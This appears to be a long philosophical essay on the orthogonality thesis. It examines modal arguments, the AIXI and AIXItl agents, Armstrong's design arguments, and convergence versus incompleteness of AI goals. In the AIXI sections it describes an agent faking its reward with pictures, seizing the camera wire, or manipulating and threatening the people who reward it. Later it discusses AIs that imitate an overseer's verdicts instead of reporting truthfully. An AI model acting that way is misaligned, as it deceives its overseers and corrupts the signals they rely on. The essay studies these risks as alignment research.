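**□∀x (if Int(x) = k, then Goal(x) ≠ paperclips)**

The box □ means "it is necessary that", and ∀x means "for every agent x". Convergence would require much more than this statement, but it is hard to see how even this much could be true without anyone having noticed.

It could be a theorem that no brilliant agent wants paperclips for their own sake. The description of such an agent might contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed, just as Euler's sum of powers conjecture had a counterexample among the fifth powers that nobody knew of until Lander and Parkin found it. Geraschenko expects that there are theorems of roughly this kind, though he hasn't stated one. A proof would have to derive the conclusion from the agent's skill at prediction and planning. Any premise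 about what agents ought to want would beg the question, unless the proof also showed that skilled planners want what they ought to.

The necessity could instead resemble the one about water. Suppose scientists discovered that everything people have ever called intelligent works by a single process, and that this process includes caring about other minds. Someone following Kripke might then conclude that nothing without this process could be intelligent in any possible world.

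The trouble with this argument is that a machine that lacks the process might still forecast and plan better than any human, even if it doesn't deserve the word "intelligent". Similarly, the liquid in the other world's lakes may still quench thirst, even though it isn't water. Chalmers makes much the same point when he says that someone who seems to imagine water without hydrogen is imagining a real possibility, a world with some other watery liquid, but describing it wrongly.

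Bostrom defines intelligence by what an agent can do, so the term works more like "clock" than like "water". If every clock so far had contained gears, that wouldn't show that a clock without gears was impossible, because anything that keeps and shows the time well enough is a clock. So a discovery about the mechanism inside known intelligent beings could not refute his thesis through an argument like Kripke's about water. A refutation would have to show that intelligence necessarily restricts an agent's goals whatever mechanism produces it, and, for the metaphysical version, even under other laws of physics.

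It would also have to distinguish between motives that lead to the same plans. A superintelligent factory manager who makes paperclips for a salary would have to be possible, at least if the salary paid for something worthwhile, but one who made them the same way for their own sake would have to be impossible.

The most promising candidates for a hidden necessity linking intelligence to goals seem to involve consciousness, because philosophers already take hidden necessities about the mind seriously. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some think that the physical facts necessitate all the mental facts, although nobody could derive the mental facts by reasoning alone. One might similarly propose that any system that plans well enough must be conscious, and that any conscious being must want to avoid its own suffering. If both links were necessary, an agent that wanted nothing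 except paperclips would be impossible above some level of intelligence. But an agent that wanted paperclips and its own comfort would still be possible, and it could be just as indifferent to people. Consciousness would guarantee benevolence only if it brought concern for everyone's suffering, and the existence of cruel people makes that doubtful.

Häggström grants that people seem more prone than other animals to reflect on their final goals, and that "extrapolating wildly" might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. Such a trend could be a reason to expect some superintelligences to change their goals, but it couldn't show that a superintelligence that keeps the goal of making paperclips is impossible.

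These arguments don't rule out a hidden necessity, but they show that it would have to be a strange one. Since no known candidate fits, the metaphysical version of the thesis looks probable.

### The size of the space of possible minds

Another argument for the thesis doesn't depend on any particular design. Bostrom introduces it with Yudkowsky's example of a mistake on the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought of the woman as attractive in herself and never asked whether a giant insect would find her so. Bostrom expects a real alien to share at least some of our concerns, such as food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these at all.

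On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses numbers to illustrate the variety of possible minds. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, a number with 301,030 digits. For any property P, the claim that some mind has P therefore has that many chances to be true. Most strings of a million bits presumably describe nothing that could think, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ described a mind, the number of minds would still have about 300,030 digits.

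The argument is persuasive as long as one thinks of each mind as a separate lottery ticket. If each of N minds had an independent chance p of having P, the chance that none of them had it would be:

**(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ**

When N has 300,000 digits, the chance that no mind has P is practically zero, even if p is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the calculation assumes that p is greater than zero. If P is impossible, then p = 0 and the chance that no mind has it is exactly 1, however many minds there are. The dispute is over whether p is zero, so counting minds can't settle it. The minds aren't independent either, because anything that stops one from having P may stop all the others for the same reason.

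### Brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

The argument from numbers also seems to prove too much. If there are so many possible minds that some brilliant one must want only paperclips, then presumably some brilliant one must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself on Arbital, along with a similar one about circular preferences, and largely accepts both. He says a sceptic could agree that minds with the false belief exist and still expect them to be weak, defective in other ways, limited in how intelligent they could become, or unlikely ever to occur. The sceptic could say the same of minds that want only paperclips, so on its own the argument supports at best the "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

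Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of one argument in the spirit of Hume. When a mind ranks curing cancer above making paperclips, something in its workings causes it to do so, and a mind with different workings could rank them the other way round. Yudkowsky points out that each statement in this argument is equally true of arithmetic, since something in a mind's workings also causes it to judge that 2 + 2 = 4, and a mind with different workings could judge otherwise.

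He replies that the better arguments for orthogonality don't carry over to arithmetic. A machine that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will make wrong predictions. For example, if it needs five bolts and has two boxes of two, it will start work and come up one short. But a machine that wants paperclips can still count the bolts correctly. One can change how a machine ranks outcomes without changing how it predicts the behaviour of matter, because, as Yudkowsky puts it, there is no tiny preference relation "among the quarks" for it to get wrong.

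Preferences also differ from beliefs in how an agent treats them when it examines itself. An agent that thinks the sky is very probably green also knows that it might be blue and that it could check with a camera, so it has a reason to look and to revise its belief. An agent that wants paperclips gets no similar reason to revise its goal from looking at the sky, because giving up the goal would lead to fewer paperclips whatever the camera showed. This difference answers the argument that an agent that believes the sky is green will want to keep that belief, since it would regard any other as false, just as a paperclip agent will want to keep its goal.

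The contrast is slightly overstated, because great intelligence can go with a false belief about arithmetic if the belief is obscure enough. Euler, one of the most brilliant mathematicians ever, presumably believed his false conjecture about powers, and he could do so because hardly anything else he worked on depended on it. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5, by contrast, would interfere with almost all of an agent's other thinking. The question for orthogonality is therefore whether wanting paperclips would interfere in the same way. The argument about connecting forecasts to actions gives a reason to think that it wouldn't.

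The paperclip agent need not believe that paperclips are better than people. In what Yudkowsky calls the deeper way to understand the case, it considers only which actions would produce more paperclips, and it can judge that correctly. A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are objectively true, might say that preferring paperclips to people is the same sort of mistake as thinking that 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that doesn't consider which outcomes are better wouldn't be making that mistake, so its actions wouldn't be evidence for or against moral realism.

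The argument from numbers is therefore a weak argument for brilliant paperclip agents. But anyone who says that all AIs will want some particular thing should still be able to say what all AIs have in common.

### Moral truths that would motivate any agent

Even this version of the thesis conflicts with some philosophical views, on which grasping a moral truth necessarily motivates the person or agent who grasps it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this "universalist moral internalism". He distinguishes it from the more common view that people who call an act right are saying, among other things, that it motivates them, which allows for a paperclip agent that never calls anything right. If the universalist view is correct, and a superintelligence could not fail to grasp moral truths, then every superintelligence would have some motive to do good. Bostrom answers that an agent might be perfectly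 intelligent in his narrow sense but lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires. He adds that even if beliefs alone can motivate an agent, a strong enough standing desire for something else could override them. A universalist can reply that lacking this faculty would make the agent worse at predicting or planning. This would be a real objection to the thesis, but the universalist would have to identify something the agent gets wrong, such as a forecast of how people will respond to a moral argument. If the agent can predict everything people will say and do about morality, saying that it doesn't "truly understand" morality does not contradict Bostrom's claim.

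## Whether the laws of nature allow such agents

A superintelligent paperclip agent is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. Those laws forbid many things that logic permits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that finite space and energy cannot accommodate every logically possible arrangement of matter. They also mention the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold. An agent that stored infinitely many plans in a shoebox would violate this bound, even though it involves no obvious contradiction.

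Something can be nomologically possible even if nobody could ever bring it about. For example, an atom-for-atom copy of Shakespeare's brain would break no law of nature, but nobody could make one.

The laws of nature may limit how intelligent any agent can be, whatever it wants. Such a limit would tell us nothing about goals, so the physical version of the thesis is best put as a conditional:

**For every level k and every goal g: if ◇∃x (Int(x) = k), then ◇∃x (Int(x) = k and Goal(x) = g)**

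In the physical version, ◇ means "the laws of nature allow that". This version would be false if those laws capped the intelligence of paperclip agents at a lower level than that of benevolent agents, but not if they capped all agents at the same level. Armstrong's argument for the physical version starts with agents that the laws of nature do not allow.

### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) describes AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. In each cycle, the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward up to some final cycle m, without knowing beforehand what sort of environment it is in.

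AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world. It drops the programs that conflict with what has happened so far and weights the others by simplicity. A program L bits long gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the practice of keeping every consistent hypothesis to Epicurus, and the preference for simple ones to William of Ockham. AIXI then compares all possible policies:

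**AIXI's policy = the π that maximises Σ 2⁻ᴸ (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)**

The sum runs over all programs that fit the history, k is the current cycle, and the r's are the rewards π would earn if a given program were the real world. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and recalculates.

Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button, only two programs fit its history, and only the next reward matters. Under a 10-bit program, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. Under a 12-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4, right scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI presses left. If right gave 5 under the 12-bit program, AIXI would press right. If AIXI presses left and gets no reward, it discards the 10-bit program because that program no longer fits the history.

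Only the rewards determine AIXI's goal. To make AIXI produce paperclips, someone would connect its reward input to a device that sends a reward of 1 for each new paperclip. To make it plant trees, they would connect a device that counts trees, without changing the formula. Armstrong therefore argues that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that AIXI will pursue that goal.

AIXI is not quite neutral between goals, because it has to learn what earns reward. As Genewein and colleagues note, complicated reward rules start with less weight, so AIXI would probably need more experience to learn a complicated goal than a simple one.

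Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Armstrong's description of AIXI as the theoretically best agent among those that maximise a reward signal therefore needs qualification. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action decides all later reward. In one world, action A leads to reward for ever and action B to none, and in the other it is the reverse, so any agent fails completely in one of them.

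The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a perverse choice of language AIXI will stick to almost any fixed routine. The perverse language gives great weight to a world in which any departure from the routine ends all reward, so AIXI follows the routine unless it expects very little reward from doing so. This makes AIXI a less reliable model of intelligence, but it is not much of an objection to orthogonality because it doesn't favour one goal over another.

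### Why AIXI cannot exist, and what AIXItl changes

No computer, however large, could run AIXI. It must consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce another output. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that standard AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is sure to settle on the right one. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to establish. If one accepts any action within a small margin of the best and adjusts the definition of value, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on one, though nobody could tell when they had.

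None of AIXI's hypotheses about the world includes AIXI itself, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. The post *intuitive explanation of aixi* also remarks that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself.

Hutter designed a second agent, AIXItl, to be computable. It chooses among programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that would follow. Before it begins, AIXItl checks every proof up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that these proofs show never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

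Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimates are always at least as high as those of any candidate within its limits that has a short enough proof. But AIXItl may miss some good agents, because a candidate can act well without being able to justify a high estimate.

AIXItl is computable, but no physical computer could run it at a useful size. It takes about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle, in addition to the search for proofs. If l is 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Programs that short could hardly do anything intelligent, and longer ones would require even more steps.

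### Wanting paperclips or wanting reward

On Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees with Armstrong that unlimited agents can have any goal, but he doesn't count AIXItl as an example, because it can care only about its own sensory input. Suppose a camera counts paperclips and AIXItl gets a reward for each one. Holding a picture of a paperclip up to the camera would bring the same reward as a real one, and taking over the wire from the camera might bring far more. Hutter had earlier written that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, or hack into the reward feedback directly, though he expected an agent whose rewards served its survival to resist the hacking.

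AIXI is then like the factory manager who makes paperclips for a salary, because its final goal is reward and paperclips are a means to it. If so, Armstrong's pairing of goals with reward signals shows only that an ideal agent could have almost any instrumental goal, which nobody disputes. In a footnote, he sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal, but this objection is about those difficulties. If the counting device were perfect and nobody could tamper with it, AIXI would behave just as if it wanted paperclips.

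*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward. It replaces the reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy exists. ("Continuous" here means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference to the utility.) Such an agent could, for example, seek surprises without receiving a reward for them. But its utility depends only on what it does and observes, so an agent built to value paperclips would value a perfect fake as much as a real one.

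*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) offers a way around this. The agent first infers a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. An agent that counted the paperclips in its model would gain nothing by holding up a picture of paperclips, because it would know it was a picture. The agent's designers would still have to specify what counts as a paperclip in a model whose form they can't predict.

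Armstrong's other unlimited agent avoids most of the problem. He imagines a version of Laplace's demon, a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, computes the future course of events and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. Since the demon calculates the actual state of the world, it could count paperclips and ignore pictures of them. This makes it a better example than AIXI of an unlimited agent that could have any goal, but Armstrong acknowledges that neither could exist in practice.

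### The unlimited designer

To get from these agents to physical ones, Armstrong proposes a thought experiment:

1. In theory, there could be an unlimited agent with goal G.
2. Its task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G.
3. Because its intelligence is unlimited, it finds the limited agent that is best at accomplishing G.
4. This limited agent is a highly intelligent physical agent with goal G.

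He adds that it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible. This is right, because whether the laws of nature allow a machine doesn't depend on who designed it.

As a proof, the argument assumes its conclusion in the last step. Armstrong writes that if the designer can succeed, the AI can exist, but a critic can agree with this and deny that the designer can succeed. An unlimited designer will find a design if there is one, but it can't build something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. Suppose that some unknown law prevents brilliant agents from wanting paperclips for their own sake. The designer would then search through every machine that nature allows without finding such an agent, and might have to settle for a less intelligent one, or for a brilliant one that makes paperclips for pay.

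An agent can also accomplish G without having G as a final goal. If powerful rivals destroyed every agent that wanted paperclips, the designer might do best with an agent that sincerely wanted something else and produced paperclips as a by-product. Paperclips would still be among this agent's goals by Armstrong's test, which depends only on outcomes, but they would not be its final goal in Bostrom's sense. And if G is easy, such as counting the coins in a jar, the best design may not be intelligent at all. We could instead ask the designer for the most intelligent agent whose final goal is G, but we would still need a reason to think this agent would be very intelligent.

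If nature allows a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, the argument about connecting forecasts to actions suggests that a designer could make one devoted to paperclips by changing only which plans it carries out. No known physical law prevents this. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and Bremermann's limit sets a maximum speed of computation, but both apply equally to computations about paperclips and human welfare.

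### What a denier must accept

Armstrong also lists what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. There must be some goal G such that no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world. He says that the denier must then accept six more claims:

- A being with goal G and as much intelligence, time and resources as it liked would fail to design such an algorithm.
- A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
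- A human society with great resources that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.
- The same is true of any alien society.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce a highly efficient agent that follows G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he also rightly says that all six derive from the claim that no such algorithm can exist. If none can exist, nobody can design one, and neither training nor evolution can produce one. The claim that no society could achieve G also follows if, like Armstrong, one treats the society itself as an algorithm with goal G. So a critic who believes that no such algorithm can exist has nothing more to defend by accepting the six claims. The list shows vividly what that belief implies, but it doesn't add six separate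 arguments against it.

A society that pursued G efficiently for its own sake would show that the laws of nature allow an efficient agent with goal G. Armstrong thinks that denying such a society is possible goes against everything we know about human nature. A country could surely devote itself to making paperclips if aliens paid it enough, but the paperclips would be an instrumental goal, so this wouldn't show that an agent could want them for their own sake. Better evidence comes from things that people have wanted for their own sake, such as revenge. Clever, vengeful people are strong evidence against a law that would make every agent of human intelligence kind, but much weaker evidence against a law that forbids only paperclip agents or one that takes effect only far above human intelligence.

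Believers in convergence have to accept Armstrong's list for nearly every goal, so it is a bigger problem for them than for someone who denies the thesis because of one obscure goal.

### What unlimited agents leave out

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano writes that the only robust argument he sees for orthogonality is that unlimited agents can probably have any goal. He finds even this "a bit dicey", and adds that it has no bearing on efficiency. An agent with unlimited computing power can succeed inefficiently, by trying everything, but physical agents have limited resources. Christiano therefore thinks that if "can exist" means physically possible, the thesis has to be about agents that use their resources well.

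Suppose that the largest computer the laws of nature allow could run a benevolent agent at level 100 on some scale of intelligence. A paperclip agent on the same computer would reach only level 98, because it has to use a tenth of its computing power to keep its goal stable. The physical version of the thesis would then be false at levels 99 and 100, although a superintelligent paperclip agent would still be possible. We could not discover this by studying AIXI, because it has unlimited computing power and would lose nothing by using some to keep its goal stable. The strong thesis concerns whether such penalties exist.

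Yudkowsky answers that researchers have been working towards more limited agents. In early 2017 he described designs for agents that can reason about themselves, keep their goals when they modify themselves, and have any utility function. Their computing time is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a statement of size n, then even n = 10 gives 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. He argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing all sapient life must claim that researchers could make these designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips. This is a good reply to someone who confidently predicts that outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone could make the designs efficient for either goal.

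### Laws that nobody has discovered

We know of no law of nature that links intelligence to particular goals, but there may be one we haven't discovered. The agent is physically possible only if no law, known or unknown, forbids it.

The argument that a paperclip agent is physically possible takes steps that work in familiar cases and assumes that they will go on working. An engineer in 1890 could have argued in the same way that a ship can travel faster than light, since adding thrust to the fastest ship would make it faster, and this could be repeated. Nobody knew of a law against this until 1905, when Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity, according to which the energy needed grows without limit as the ship approaches the speed of light.

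How much our ignorance of a law counts against its existence depends on how likely we were to have noticed it. Let p be the initial probability that there is such a law, and d the chance that someone would have found it by now if there were. After nobody has found it, the probability is:

**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

If p is 20% and d is 50%, the probability falls to about 11%. But if the law takes effect only far above human intelligence, d is probably small, because nobody has been able to study agents that intelligent. With d at 5%, the probability stays above 19%. So anyone who thinks such a law is very unlikely needs a reason to give it a low probability from the start.

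*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, which makes evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". It therefore dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. But even if every intelligence needs some values, it may not need any particular ones. Owls learn where to find mice, bees learn where to find flowers, and a paperclip agent would learn where to find steel. The argument also concerns evolved intelligence, whereas a law of nature against such agents would have to cover every process that could produce them, including deliberate design.

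A law of nature against superintelligent agents that want only paperclips seems unlikely, mainly because it would have to forbid making paperclips for their own sake but not for pay. Known laws of physics don't distinguish between machines by their purpose. So if the laws of nature allow superintelligence at all, they probably allow a superintelligence that wants only paperclips.

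## Arguments that people could build AI with almost any goal

The laws of nature may allow a machine that nobody could build, so Armstrong argues separately about what people could make. He claims that if people could build human-level AIs, there would be "extremely little constraint" on the final goals those AIs could have, apart from his usual exclusions. He makes the same claim about superintelligent AIs. He defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average person, perhaps counting only tasks that people can do over the internet.

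Because the claim is conditional, a critic has to find something that would stop people from building AIs with certain goals but not from building AIs in general. Showing that AI is hard to build doesn't refute the claim.

The claim also doesn't predict which goals the first such AIs will have. Armstrong expects a particular team to build them with particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For designers, he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

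### Four ways to give a human-level AI an unusual goal

The thesis is easiest to defend for an AI whose utility function is a separate part of its program. A programmer can change the AI's goal by replacing that part, without changing the code for forecasting and planning. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true of such designs, as long as the function controls the AI. Some utility functions only describe behavior. For example, editing an economist's formula for a shopper's preferences won't change what the shopper buys.

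Armstrong doesn't rely on these designs, because neural networks and people have no separate utility function. Such designs may also take a lot of computation to run. *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a system with a separate goal has to search for a good plan whenever it acts. A specialised system does most of that work once, during training, and can ignore anything irrelevant to its job. This is a good reason to doubt that people will build AIs with replaceable goals, but it hardly restricts which goals they could build in. An engineer who wants a paperclip AI can train a specialised one and save the same computation, though she can't then turn it into a tree-planting AI by changing one file.

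Armstrong also argues that an AI could have any goal that any person has ever had. His examples include religious saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and the crowds who enjoyed public executions. If people could copy a person's brain into a computer, the copy would have that person's goals. He thinks it reasonable to expect that other kinds of AI could have human goals too, because human minds are our only real model of general intelligence and human goals are the easiest for us to understand.

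The argument about copies is sound, but people could learn to build human-level AI without learning to copy brains. A copied brain would also have all of its owner's other motives, and probably nobody has ever wanted only paperclips. Armstrong suggests altering the copy, for example by taking a charity worker devoted to saving people she never meets and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits this is speculative. Her wish to save lives may depend on feelings about suffering that paperclips would never evoke, in which case there is no single part to replace.

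People's instrumental goals vary even more than their final ones. Someone who wants only to stay alive will work hard at filling in forms or walking dogs if forced to at gunpoint, and will be as intelligent as before. Armstrong proposes building the gunman and the victim into one AI. One part measures progress towards goal G and punishes or erases the other if there is too little. The other is a human-level AI that wants above all to survive. He also suggests a milder version modelled on a firm and its employee, with an internal reward in place of wages.

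The gunman can be a simple device, which makes the design easier to build. But the victim, like AIXItl, could fool a camera with pictures, so the whole system has the goal of making paperclips only in the sense that it reliably makes them while the measurements are accurate. Armstrong adds that a humanlike victim would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. But a designer couldn't count on this, since many employees work for decades without coming to care about their employer's product.

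His remaining proposals alter AIs that people can already build. Flipping a few bits at random might give an AI a new goal. It would probably also make the AI less intelligent, but improving it further might restore its intelligence without completely undoing the change of goal. An "anti-agent" would do everything it could to frustrate some other agent, even a dead one. People could also join two AIs in one program, with a procedure for negotiating a shared goal.

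If the original agents have utility functions U₁ and U₂, an anti-agent opposed to the first has the goal −U₁. A joint agent might have this goal, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much U₁ counts:

**wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂**

This gives infinitely many new goals, but they concern only things that at least one of the original agents cared about. Combining an AI that wants clean rivers with one that wants good chess won't produce one that wants paperclips. Random changes might, but nobody could choose the result in advance.

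Armstrong concludes that people could "nearly certainly" use such methods to build a human-level AI with any goal they can understand. That seems too confident. His arguments make it likely that people could build AI with a very wide range of goals, especially goals that a device can measure reliably. The arguments are weaker for a goal like justice, which nobody knows how to measure, unless people can copy someone who already has that goal.

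### Joining a question-answerer to a planner

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence. People would probably get there through some longer process, such as directed evolution or an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. One of his replies is about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. If people could build one, he argues, they could also do the following:

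1. Build a human-level AI with goal G.
2. Have it list the actions it might take.
3. Have it ask the Oracle what would result from each.
4. Have it take the action that best achieves G.

Armstrong counts the combined system as a superintelligent AI with goal G. He infers that if the thesis is wrong, nobody can build an Oracle.

As described, the system might not be superintelligent, because the human-level part has to think of the actions. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and asking about all of them at a million a second would take about three million years. The human-level part would have to choose which plans to ask about, and might never think of the best ones.

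*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a question-answering AI with no goals of its own, but warns that a user could turn it into an agent. The user would build a system that repeatedly asks the AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then carries out the answers. The AI would both search for actions and forecast their results, so the rest of the system would only have to supply the goal and act.

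The argument still depends on an Oracle that answers accurately whatever the asker's purpose. Genewein and colleagues point out that a question-answerer that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are the texts it produces. Someone who believes that all superintelligences converge on the same goal might therefore expect the Oracle to acquire that goal too, and to mislead anyone who wanted help making paperclips.

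It is also unclear how to train an accurate Oracle. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI trained on an engineer's verdicts about whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI can score perfectly either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These answers differ only when the code has faults that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer. A planner that consulted this AI would learn only what the engineer would believe about each plan. The theorem shows that such methods cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not rule out an honest Oracle, so Armstrong's premise could still be true.

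If the Oracle is honest, the argument works well, but only when G is a goal that a human-level AI can already have. This is because the argument extends a goal from human-level AI to superintelligence. It doesn't show that we could build a superintelligence devoted to a kind of mathematical beauty that only a superintelligence could appreciate.

### Convergence and incompleteness

Armstrong names two claims that would contradict his thesis about superintelligence. He defines convergence as the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. A reader of his draft asked what "small" was relative to, and he specifies in the published paper that the set must be smaller than the present range of human motives. He defines incompleteness as the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. This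 is a stronger claim than the one in his draft, which required only a few unreachable goals.

Convergence implies incompleteness, because if people can give AI only a few goals, they can't give it large categories of others. The reverse doesn't hold, because people might be unable to build in whole categories of goals and still have an enormous number to choose from.

Armstrong argues against convergence on the grounds that the builders of a superintelligence would want it to share their goals, and would try to prevent convergence if they suspected it. An immoral designer, for example, would program the AI not to care about morality. For convergence to be true, such attempts would have to fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers knew about the problem. A self-improving AI would also have to be unable to keep its own goal.

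He also asks why the failures should all lead to the same few goals, when bugs and accidents usually produce more varied results.

Determination alone wouldn't overcome convergence. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and they all failed because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. Armstrong's argument is persuasive because convergence would require many attempts with very different aims to all fail, and nobody has identified a common reason why they should.

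His case is much weaker against incompleteness, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If goals fall into 100 large categories, and each has a 90% chance of being reachable independently of the rest, the chance that all 100 are reachable is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so incompleteness is almost certain. The chance that five or fewer are reachable is less than 1 in 10⁸⁷. In reality, the categories aren't independent, because one obstacle could block many at once. But an obstacle would have to block nearly all of them to make convergence likely.

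It is easier to think of an obstacle that blocks only some categories of goals. According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful AIs with limited computing power. For example, an AI that retrains its own parts may only be able to check their work properly against its sensory data. People could then build an AI that wanted to see paperclips through its camera, or one that wanted to hear Bach, but not one that wanted paperclips to exist. The range of possible goals would be incomplete, but AIs would not converge on the same goal. This would also be bad news, because people could build an AI that wanted to see people looking well, but not one that wanted them to be well.

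One reader of Armstrong's draft suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that this ability might lead every mind to the same goal. Philosophers dislike arbitrariness, for instance, and the ultimate philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Armstrong replied that he was arguing only that such convergence is very unlikely, and asked why the suggestion should be more plausible for philosophical ability than for mathematical ability. Another reader objected that an agent with a definite goal wouldn't achieve it any better by switching to a less arbitrary one. The first reader answered that people have vague values and tendencies rather than definite goals, and that the same might be true of any agent produced by evolution.

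This is a good answer, since an AI with no definite goal has less reason to protect what it starts with. But AIs that start with different tendencies could still reach different goals through reflection, so the answer is far from establishing that their goals would converge.

### One method or many

Arbital lists three narrower claims that it says matter more in practice than the thesis itself:

- Implementation dependence is the claim that the methods open to people are varied enough to produce both AIs that are aligned with human values and AIs that are not.
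- Value loadability is the claim that people could use at least one method that leaves them free to give an advanced AI any goal.
- Pragmatic inevitability is the claim that there is some goal G such that almost every method people could use leads to an AI that behaves as if it is pursuing G, perhaps among other goals.

Value loadability is stronger than the claim that people could produce each goal somehow. If m stands for a method that people could use, the two claims are:

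**Each goal has a method: ∀g ∃m (m can produce an AI with goal g)**

**One method works for every goal: ∃m ∀g (m can produce an AI with goal g)**

Even if there is a method for giving an AI each possible goal, there may be no single method that works for all of them. If people had a general method, anyone who could specify human welfare precisely could use it to give an AI that goal. Without one, they would still have to find the method that works for human welfare, even if they knew that it existed.

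Armstrong's arguments mostly support the claim that for each goal there is some way to build an AI with that goal, because he uses different methods for different goals. Replaceable utility functions, the gunman design and the Oracle would each work for many goals, so they also give some support to value loadability.

Implementation dependence requires far less. It is true if at least one method produces an aligned AI and at least one doesn't. Arbital presents it as refuting pragmatic inevitability, but both can be true, because pragmatic inevitability is only a claim about "almost every" method. If 999 methods out of 1,000 produced AIs that cared only about their own survival, and the last produced an aligned AI, people could build an aligned AI but would be unlikely to do so by accident.

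Another reader of Armstrong's draft raised the more hopeful possibility that if an AI's values can drift at all, they might soon drift to the right ones, so that only a deliberate effort could produce a dangerous AI. Armstrong's argument about determined designers doesn't answer this, because it concerns people who are trying to prevent convergence. His point that accidents usually produce varied results is more relevant, and it makes convergence on the right values look doubtful.

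### Producing, choosing and verifying a goal

Saying that people "could build" an AI with a certain goal can mean that they could produce it by accident, produce it on purpose, or produce it on purpose and verify that they had succeeded.

A bug could give an AI an odd goal without developers having any control over the result, but giving an AI a chosen goal is harder. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and every paperclip in training is made of steel wire. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants bent steel wire could then earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, and the training method may produce any agent that behaves that way, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal outside training. Real methods may favour some of these agents over others, so developers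 might do better if they understood which ones. Armstrong adds that programmers may install exactly the goal they intended and only later realise that it wasn't what they wanted.

Testing an AI's behaviour is a limited way to verify its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions: the observer can see everything relevant and design new environments for the agent, and the agent pursues its goal perfectly in all of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that, with less ideal evidence, observers can narrow an AI's behaviour in new situations to a range but can't determine it exactly.

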